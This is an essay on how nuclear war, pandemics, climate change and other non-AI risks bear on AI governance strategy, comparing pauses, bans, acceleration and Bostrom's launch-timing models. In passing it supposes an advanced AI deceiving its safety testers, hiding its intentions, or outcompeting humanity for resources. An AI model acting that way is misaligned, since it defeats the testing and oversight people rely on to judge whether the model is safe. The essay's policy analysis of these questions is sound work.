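# Existential risks other than AI and what they mean for AI governance strategy

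## Existential risks, AI governance and theories of victory

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or leave the survivors in a condition from which they could never recover. Advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI at or beyond human level across most cognitive work, is one possible source. Others include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and permanent tyranny. Dafoe (2022) defines AI governance as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the hope that these lead to good decisions.

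People planning AI governance to prevent extinction usually focus on reducing the risk from AI, but the policies they consider also affect other existential risks. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that held for a century might remove most of the danger from AI, but humanity would spend that century facing nuclear weapons and engineered viruses without whatever help advanced AI could have given. A race to build advanced AI first might shorten that exposure, or it might start a war. So the policy that most reduces AI risk may not be the one that most reduces total existential risk.

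### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential to develop well. A pandemic that killed everyone would be the simplest case.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity (10% is a common threshold) but does not necessarily end its future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He considered the difference between the two wars far greater, because only the second destroys all the history that might have followed. A war that killed 99% of people would be a global catastrophe,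 and whether it was also an existential one would depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom expects that civilization would eventually recover even from a complete collapse, so anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail. This matters for nuclear war and climate change, where mass death is much easier to picture than extinction.

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, the first of which is extinction. In the second, humanity survives but stagnates permanently and never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum. In the third, it reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. One of his examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological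 change. He also lists the ability to build superintelligent minds among the powers of a mature civilization, so an irreversible ban on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk in terms of lost value. They argue that this ties the field to the values of one group, which is utilitarian, favours the technological enhancement of human beings and gives great weight to the far future. Most people do not share that outlook. The objection has force against counting stagnation as an existential risk, since someone who does not value technological maturity has little reason to regret its absence. It has much less force against counting extinction, which people with very different values want to avoid.

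### The other risks

In AI strategy, the other risks are existential and global catastrophic risks from sources other than AI acting against human control. A large nuclear war could kill people through its explosions and through the famine that might follow if smoke blocked sunlight. Natural pandemics begin when a new disease spreads, while engineered pandemics would come from pathogens that people had altered to spread or kill more effectively. Climate change could cause suffering on a vast scale, though Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, told Andy Fitch in an interview that he finds it hard to say how it would kill everyone. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have threatened humanity for its whole existence, and Bostrom infers from our long survival that they are unlikely to wipe us out in any one century.

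Two further risks, unforeseen technologies and lasting tyranny, are harder to picture. Unforeseen technologies are a danger because there may be some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly suffers devastation by default, as Bostrom (2019) suggests in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*. In lasting tyranny, which Ord calls a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can ever remove it. This is a case of lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that people can no longer change.

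Some conditions add to these dangers without being existential catastrophes themselves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Ord's term "risk factor" for a situation or event that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one. Their example is a great-power war, which might leave humanity's future intact but still push states to use weapons of mass destruction or fund new and worse ones. Ord also treats climate change mainly as a risk factor, and thinks its effect on other dangers is larger than the risk it poses directly.

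### Risks that build up and risks that come once

A state risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way while countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk is a one-off risk from going through a change, and the usual example is the first launch of superintelligence. Bostrom, who set out the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, calls this second kind step risk.

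If a state risk has a constant probability *p* of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An early post in a series by Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, uses 1% a year as an illustration, which comes to about 63% over a century. The background rate is the value of *p* for an existential catastrophe from all risks other than AI combined.

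A high background rate of risk is a reason to leave the vulnerable condition soon, whereas a high transition risk is a reason to prepare first, if preparation makes the transition safer. The Forum entry warns that there is no general presumption for or against postponing a transition. It also suggests that most existential risk lies in transitions, because human-made risks are the larger share and tend to be transition risks. That inference seems hasty, since nuclear war is human-made but its risk accumulates year by year, and the same may be true of engineered pandemics once the methods exist.

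AI does not belong wholly on the transition side either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a frontier AI company and divides the hazard from its systems into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability and accrues each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and depends on how much capability increases, not how fast. If a company makes the same gains over more months, the total hazard from training stays the same, but the total from operating its models grows. During a full pause the company trains nothing stronger, so the only hazard comes from the models it already runs. In Gan's model, slowing down is worthwhile only because it allows time for safety research, which lowers the hazard of every later system.

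### What a theory of victory has to do

In a later post for Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Bullock argue that AI governance should start from a desired end state. They borrow the phrase "theory of victory" from military strategy and use it to mean that end state together with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Part of their reason is that a policy aimed at one threat can undermine the policies that deal with another, and planners who work through a list of threats may not notice.

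They set two requirements for the end state. First, it must provide existential security, meaning that existential risk is negligible and stays so for a very long time. They suggest an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. A low but constant risk is not enough because it accumulates over time, as the 63% figure shows. Second, the end state must keep humanity's options open. A secure world locked into a dystopia fails this requirement, and so does one locked into mediocrity, because people would have lost the chance to work out what relationship with AI they want.

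The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It also has to tell people what to do, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI does not qualify, even if one does. Finally, the whole theory should be robust, meaning that it works across the plausible scenarios for when advanced AI arrives, how quickly it improves and how hard it is to make safe. Katzke and Bullock accept that no single plan is likely to do this, and expect a set of conditional plans instead. That is sensible, but decision-makers would have to recognize which scenario they are in early enough to switch plans.

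Katzke and Bullock draw a historical comparison with the first proposals for controlling nuclear weapons. Einstein and, at one point, Edward Teller called for world government, while Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States use its brief nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament, by war if necessary. Neither plan was adopted. Katzke and Bullock argue that the mutual deterrence that followed is not existential security, because it protects the world only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally.

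Five strategies now dominate the argument over advanced AI:

- A moratorium is an internationally enforced halt to AI development beyond a set threshold.
- Strategic advantage means that one state or alliance reaches advanced AI first and uses its lead to set the rules.
- Under cooperative development, states build advanced AI subject to shared rules and verification.
- Defensive acceleration means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.
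- In sabotage deterrence, states restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to disable them.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, also from Convergence Analysis, identifies the moratorium, strategic advantage and cooperative development as the plans behind most advocacy and research in the field. It cautions that any of them might succeed without achieving existential security. Katzke and Bullock discuss defensive acceleration as a separate theory of victory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose sabotage deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model on nuclear deterrence.

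### An imperfect proxy and a tie-break

Katzke and Bullock use criteria that concern security from AI, but they briefly add that lowering existential risk from AI is an imperfect proxy for lowering existential risk in general. Advanced AI might help humanity protect itself against nuclear, biological and climate dangers, so the theory of victory that is best for AI risk might not be best overall. They therefore suggest that if two theories have equal effects on AI risk, we might prefer the one that gives humanity the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

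The proxy claim is hard to dispute, but the tie-break follows from it only if earlier AI lowers the other risks on balance. If AI helped the makers of biological weapons more than it helped their opponents, the same reasoning would favour the later arrival.

Even where the assumption holds, ties will be rare. The main reason to delay advanced AI is that delay may make it safer, so supporters of a slower strategy will usually expect it to lower AI risk. In an invented example, a fast strategy brings advanced AI in 5 years with a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a slow one brings it in 25 years with an 8% chance. If AI that arrives safely ends the background risk altogether, an assumption that favors the fast strategy, then the slow strategy lowers AI risk by four percentage points but adds twenty years of exposure to other risks. The fast strategy gives the better chance of survival only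 if 0.88 is greater than 0.92 × (1 − *p*)^20, where *p* is the annual background rate, which requires a rate above roughly 0.22%. If safe AI removed only half of the background risk, the threshold would be about twice as high. A tie-breaking rule can't settle such a case because it doesn't provide any of these quantities.

It also leaves open which benefits count. Bostrom (2012) proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, earlier access to AI matters so far as it lowers total existential risk, and the medical or economic gains are secondary. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom instead considers the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are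 often worth accepting. Two readers who agree on every probability could still choose different strategies if they apply different standards.

### Four ways the other risks bear on AI strategy

Other existential risks accumulate while the world waits for AI. How strongly this favours developing AI sooner depends on how high those risks are each year and how much AI could reduce them. In his book on superintelligence, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI, which grow with time, to be low compared with the step risk of the transition to AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, identifies this as a big reason why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. A reader who thought the state risks were much higher could accept the rest of his reasoning and want faster hardware progress.

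AI can also make the other risks worse or better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that future systems will speed up the development of dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can do harm without being very advanced, because a perceived arms race between states can already discourage cooperation on other dangers. They deliberately leave out AI's benefits, so their paper doesn't estimate whether AI raises or lowers these risks overall. The effect may well differ from one risk to the next, and the same system could help design both a vaccine and a pathogen.

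An AI strategy could also set off one of the other catastrophes. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that destabilizing advances in AI could raise the odds of great-power conflict, but their remedy relies on threats of sabotage between nuclear-armed states. A moratorium would also need enforcement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a *Time* essay that Katzke and Bullock quote, said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Strategic advantage raises the risk of tyranny, because whoever holds a decisive lead in AI might be able to make their rule permanent.

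Finally, the other risks can undermine AI governance. Ord describes a century in which countries under constant pressure from climate change squabble over who must do what, which leaves them less prepared for everything else. War would probably do more damage to AI governance. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said that work on the atomic bomb began because his side was at war and German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Governments in that position would find it hard to keep an agreement to slow down AI, and even harder to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres.

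## The case for reaching advanced AI sooner

The oldest argument for speed concerns the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. It assumes that superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things, including weapons, atom by atom) will both be developed eventually. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help them survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to help them survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity therefore has one great danger to get through instead of two.

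Suppose, as an invented example, that nanotechnology carries a 10% chance of extinction and superintelligence 20%, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Developing superintelligence first would then give an 80% chance of survival, compared with 72% (0.9 × 0.8) for developing nanotechnology first, even though AI is the larger risk. But if the extra time before superintelligence let people cut the AI risk to below about 11%, developing nanotechnology first would be safer.

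Nick Bostrom made the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimize the overall risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he was more guarded. He still preferred that superintelligence come before nanotechnology and accepted that this could favour haste even if superintelligence were the riskiest technology. But he added that the argument for haste assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it. If the risk falls with time, delay may be better, even though it leaves more time for other catastrophes. He could therefore set out the ordering argument and still regard faster hardware progress as undesirable.

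Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote about the order in which technologies arrive in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that a small group can speed up a technology on its own, but slowing one down requires most developers to cooperate, and stopping it requires all of them. He therefore advised people to ask which technologies should come first, given their limited power over the pace of each. He did not conclude that AI should come as fast as possible, because he thought more computing power makes it easier to build a powerful AI without understanding it but no easier to build a safe one. He now wants a global ban on advanced AI.

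### Surgery and Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for speed on different grounds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. He compares developing AI to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk each day that adds up. Surgery concentrates the risk in one day, but success brings many healthy years. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may turn up, or the patient may die first.

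The paper focuses on people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later. Bostrom planned to analyse that too, but left it for future work that he says might never get done. The omission matters a great deal because he took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and found that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

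The first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

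That figure depends almost entirely on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom later said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not what level of risk is acceptable.

### What waiting buys

The next model allows the launch to be delayed. Until the launch, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while safety research cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gained outweighs the lives lost. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years.

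In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Very fast progress soon makes AI safe enough to launch, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. Long delays are best when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

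Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The table gives the best delay in each version when the initial risk is 50%.

| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less (3% annual discount) | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after AI is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
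| Extra years also have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom says that such changes don't overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety research moves quickly, as the right-hand column shows. When it moves slowly, the recommended date shifts from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait and back again, depending on how people value their later years. The best date also isn't necessarily safe. In the last version, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching on the best date still carries about a 21% chance of catastrophe.

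An earlier launch of advanced AI suits the old and the sick better because they have less time to wait for a safer one, and it suits the poor better because they have less to lose. Bostrom argues that the best launch date is earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

### Ordinary death does most of the work

Most of the 2.5% yearly death rate comes from disease and ageing, so adding other existential risks changes the best length of delay very little. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, adding a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and everything else would shorten the nine-year delay by about four months. If the only aim were to avoid extinction, the best delay with the same 0.1% risk would be about 38 years, assuming that a successful launch ended the background risk.

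Bostrom tests a much larger change, in which the death rate doubles once advanced AI becomes possible, and calls the effect fairly modest. In one scenario, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to under seven months if the initial AI risk is 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 if it is 80%. But an extra 2.5% a year is enormous by the standards of existential risk. If it were a risk of extinction, humanity would have about an 8% chance of lasting a century.

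The paper is therefore weak evidence that nuclear war or engineered pandemics are reasons to hurry, though Bostrom takes both risks seriously. In reply to a comment, he noted that a large nuclear war, a bad engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could be devastating for living people even if humanity later recovered. He also thinks systems just short of advanced AI are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, because they could spread bioweapons or trigger a major war while new medicines were still in trials. But he says the interests of the living would favour a much slower pace if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively. Good anti-ageing drugs developed without advanced AI would also favour going slower.

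### Fast to capability, then a brief pause

A more detailed model separates the time before anyone can build advanced AI from any deliberate delay afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

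The best policy is often to reach the capability quickly and then delay deployment by a few months or years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose advanced AI would normally arrive in five years and its initial risk is 20% or 50%. If the decision-maker could bring it forward at will, the best policy in one version of the model is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which puts deployment 3.7 years ahead of the normal arrival date.

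Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows at those points, so the recommendations largely reflect his assumption about when progress happens. He gives sensible reasons for that assumption but no measurements. If the finished system could deceive its testers, the early burst of safety progress might not happen, and there would be much less reason to rush to finish the system.

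He also models safety tests and finds that launching when tests go well and waiting when they go badly does better than launching on any fixed date. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### How a pause can backfire

Nobody can simply choose the date, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve the other existential risks:

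- A pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers unrelated to AI, and to misuse of the AI that already exists.
- Calls for a pause may advertise how strategically important AI is and so intensify competition between states.
- Parties to an international agreement may cheat, or come into conflict when one accuses another of cheating.
- A recession and a loss of hope may lead people to see the world as a fight over fixed resources.
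- The machinery that enforces a pause may push the future towards totalitarianism.
- A brief moratorium may harden into a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that if the people who decide are never very old or very ill, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

The rest concern AI itself and the politics around it. Development may continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security would shift development to the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of coups. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Badly designed rules may add paperwork without improving safety. If a pause comes too early, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, people may not believe the next warning. Some campaigners may turn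 to violence. AI companies may become defensive and push safety researchers aside.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms. They also can't all result from the same pause, since some come from a pause that is evaded or never starts and others from one that works too well. He acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

The type of pause also matters. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that any such lead is only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and militarization. A verified international ban might avoid militarization but is more likely to become permanent or lead to global tyranny. He is open to a short agreement between the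 United States and China to suspend large training runs while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### Barnett on the costs of delay

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting and policy, has argued since 2023 that a long delay would be harmful and hard to end. Advanced AI might cure diseases, slow ageing and make people far richer, so a delay of decades would deprive many living people of their chance at these benefits. He thinks anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15% has good personal reasons to want advanced AI sooner, but he accepts that someone who thinks the risk is high has good reason to want a delay.

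Barnett's case against an indefinite pause starts from the falling cost of AI. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware eleven times more expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms lower the cost further, and researchers can develop them in small experiments that are hard to detect. Barnett concludes that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, and possibly a war against countries that refused to join. Over a long enough pause, the other existential risks would also become significant.

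Barnett also doubts that a temporary pause would stay temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. AI regulators would find it harder to end a pause if they demanded proof of safety, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. These arguments apply mainly to long bans, and he said he was quite uncertain about the merits of a brief one.

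Some people think that future generations outweigh all this. Barnett replies that an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AIs that replaced humanity might carry it on, and their lives might matter as much as ours. In that case, he argues, the choice is mostly about the interests of people alive today. This is the most disputable part of his case. He says nobody knows whether an AI civilization would be better or worse than a human one, so neither should be the default. But humans are the only beings known to care about the things humans care about, and a person who values those things has reason not to risk them on an unknown successor.

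### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Much of the criticism concerns whose interests count. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called the paper's moral standpoint sociopathic. He said that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's whole future on tiny chances of immortality.

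Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the standpoint as a complete ethics, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his earlier papers were even further from how they make decisions. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, which seems right. Even a fairly small concern for the future changes the results. One reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%.

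In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also suspects that the paper's disclaimers let Bostrom promote haste while denying that he recommends it. Kulveit had similarly predicted that people would cite the calculations as support for acceleration in general, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. On the question of who should decide, Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient can make the final choice and still want someone to analyse the options.

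Other critics asked why Bostrom considered so few alternatives to gambling on superintelligence. Better longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) might save some people alive today. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow, while the risk that civilization collapses before superintelligence arrives keeps accumulating.

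Another objection is that survival might not be a benefit. The models compare death, ordinary life and a much longer life. They omit the possibility that a few people use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including this outcome would lower the value of a technically successful launch, and a 1,400-year lifespan would make the servitude worse.

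## The case for slowing AI even when other risks are counted

If the aim is to prevent extinction rather than to extend the lives of people now alive, Bostrom's yearly death rate doesn't enter the calculation. Delaying AI by a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk from AI by more than it raises the risk from everything else. McAleese (2022) made rough estimates for this comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

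### A year of safety against a year of exposure

McAleese first estimates the chance that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if somebody built it immediately. He thinks it might be 90% or higher with no safety work at all. Ord estimated a 10% risk from AI over the whole century, but he assumed a serious effort to make AI safe. Researchers had done only a little of that work by 2022, so McAleese settled on 50%.

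McAleese then guesses that each further year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers the risk by about one percentage point. This amounts to guessing that the problem would take 50 years to solve. Progress might slow as researchers use up the easy problems, or speed up as more people join and can experiment on systems closer to the final one. He doesn't know how these effects would combine, so he assumes a constant rate.

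McAleese uses Ord's figures for the risk that waiting would add. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together these come to roughly 0.003% a year, so a year of waiting would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese says that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without much risk building up; the total would be about 3%.

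McAleese becomes much less sure of his answer when he counts the risks from other new technologies. Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the century, unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers at 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. He says hurrying AI might lower total risk if these dangers are larger than the danger from AI or are growing, and delaying it would lower total risk if they are smaller or shrinking.

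The two sides are less evenly matched than the figures of 8% and 10% suggest. The best launch date depends on how much risk each extra year adds and removes, and 8% spread evenly over a century is about 0.09% a year. A year of research would remove around eleven times as much risk as a year of waiting would add. On McAleese's own figures, launching at once gives a 50% chance of survival, while waiting 50 years for a solution gives about 95%.

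### If waiting buys less safety

The starting risk, the yearly improvement and the straight line are all guesses, and Ord's figures are one person's judgements. McAleese admits that his own numbers are very uncertain, but argues that an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth is good enough because existential risks differ from one another by several factors of ten. That is a fair defence for comparisons with asteroids or nuclear war, where his margin is a factor of 300, but a poor one when engineered pandemics are included, because the margin is then a factor of eleven.

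Suppose that each year of waiting reduces AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of McAleese's original rate. Natural disasters and nuclear war would still be no reason to hurry, since waiting would remove about 30 times as much risk as they added. But once the new technologies are included, waiting has little advantage. After 50 years, the AI risk would have fallen from 50% to 45%, and the overall chance of survival would be about 53%, compared with 50% if AI were launched immediately. If the other risks were twice as high as Ord thinks, waiting would not improve the chance of survival at all. At McAleese's original rate, they would have to be about fifteen times as high to cancel the benefit of waiting.

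The new dangers may also be concentrated in a short period. If half of the 8% fell within one decade, perhaps because the equipment for making pathogens became cheap, each year of that decade would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk, well below one point but well above a tenth of a point. The case for waiting is therefore strong if alignment research makes steady progress, but fragile if that research moves slowly while biology becomes more dangerous.

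McAleese's comparison does favour speed in one respect, since it assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end every other existential risk.

### Changing the order without hurrying

McAleese objects to Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. Building superintelligence sooner leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit or increase total risk.

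McAleese points out that if governments slowed dangerous work in nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones), superintelligence could arrive before those technologies without being sped up, and even if it were delayed. This applies differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to hold back technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. McAleese would also slow advanced AI and put more money into AI safety and protection against pathogens.

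Slowing other dangerous technologies as well would require more cooperation than slowing AI alone. Yudkowsky's point that slowing a technology requires the cooperation of most of its developers applies to each of them, and a plan can't include technologies nobody has foreseen. McAleese accepts that the coordination may be difficult. He falls back on the weaker claim that an extra year of AI delay might still lower total risk even if the other technologies went ahead, because AI is probably the most dangerous of them. He does not extend this claim to delays of hundreds of years. At some point, another year of alignment research would remove less risk than another year of exposure to the other technologies would add.

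Another problem with waiting is that if computer chips keep improving while AI development stands still, more groups will be able to afford to build superintelligence, including some with no money for safety. In McAleese's worst case, anybody could build it on a personal computer. He would prefer to slow hardware progress too, though he expects chip makers to resist.

For these reasons he does not count slowing AI among the actions that would help in almost any scenario. His list of such actions includes AI safety research, work on the other existential risks and keeping the peace between great powers. Reducing non-AI risks would also make a delay of any length safer.

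### Arguments for a halt

People use "slowing down" to mean quite different policies. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes slowing progress in general, for example through reduced funding; shifting effort away from the riskiest work; and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt advanced AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current methods don't let developers choose a superintelligent system's goals, so those goals will almost certainly conflict with human ones. They say the system would compete with people for the resources they need to live, and would win as surely as a top chess program beats a human player. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares spent decades on research before they decided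 it wouldn't achieve enough in time and began warning the public. MIRI's website for the book includes a draft treaty.

If they are right about AI, the size of the other risks hardly matters. Suppose superintelligence built now has a 95% chance of killing everyone, and the other risks total 1% a year, which is far above Ord's figures. Humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century-long halt, but the halt would still be the better choice if it cut the AI risk to below about 86%. The argument therefore depends on the near-certainty of disaster, and the chess comparison is weak support for that. Barten and Meindertsma use the same comparison in an article, where one reader commented that a weaker player can beat a chess program that starts without its queen, and that humans would start a conflict with many advantages. Another reader replied that an AI trained on most of the world's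 information would have large advantages of its own.

In the *Summary* of its research agenda (2026), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares a halt with a US race to superintelligence, light regulation, and mutual threats of sabotage. The team judges each option by how well it prevents loss of control over AI, misuse such as biological weapons, great-power war, and the lock-in of harmful conditions. It concludes that only a halt avoids unacceptable danger.

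MIRI would begin with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and check that they stay shut. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it. An AI disaster might then lead to a short pause, giving governments time to arrange a long moratorium. MIRI adds that the monitoring would also make it harder for terrorists to misuse AI. It rejects defensive acceleration as a substitute because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

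All of these dangers come from AI or grow worse with it. A moratorium would leave nuclear arsenals and existing methods for altering pathogens in place, and MIRI does not estimate how much risk would build up from them during the moratorium. Its proposal partly addresses this problem because narrow AI systems could continue to work on biology and medicine, so humanity would still have some help from AI in a pandemic.

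In 2023, Barten and Meindertsma, who lead the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI, cited Ord's estimate that AI is more likely to cause human extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. They proposed a ban on training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable system, first in the United States and Britain and later in other countries.

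Their ranking matches Ord's, but it leaves out the unforeseen technologies that bring McAleese's total for the other risks close to the figure for AI. A ranking also doesn't show how quickly waiting makes AI safer. Barten and Meindertsma would end the pause only after researchers had decisively solved alignment and people had addressed other problems, such as how to combine the conflicting values of everyone alive. That could take a very long time, while the other risks accumulate.

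Some campaigners now want a ban with no end date. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) bases its case on a contrast with nuclear weapons, which remain tools under human control, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (September 2026) reports on a bill in the US Congress that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. McAleese's comparison can't justify a permanent ban, because in his account the benefit of waiting is a safer launch at the end. A permanent ban makes sense if superintelligence can never be safe, but people would then have to reduce the other risks without it.

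### Calls to pace development

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to ask for something milder. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said in June that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause the most advanced AI development. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that the company thought this would require companies in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic compared the task to nuclear arms control but expected it to be harder, because AI training is easier to hide than a missile silo.

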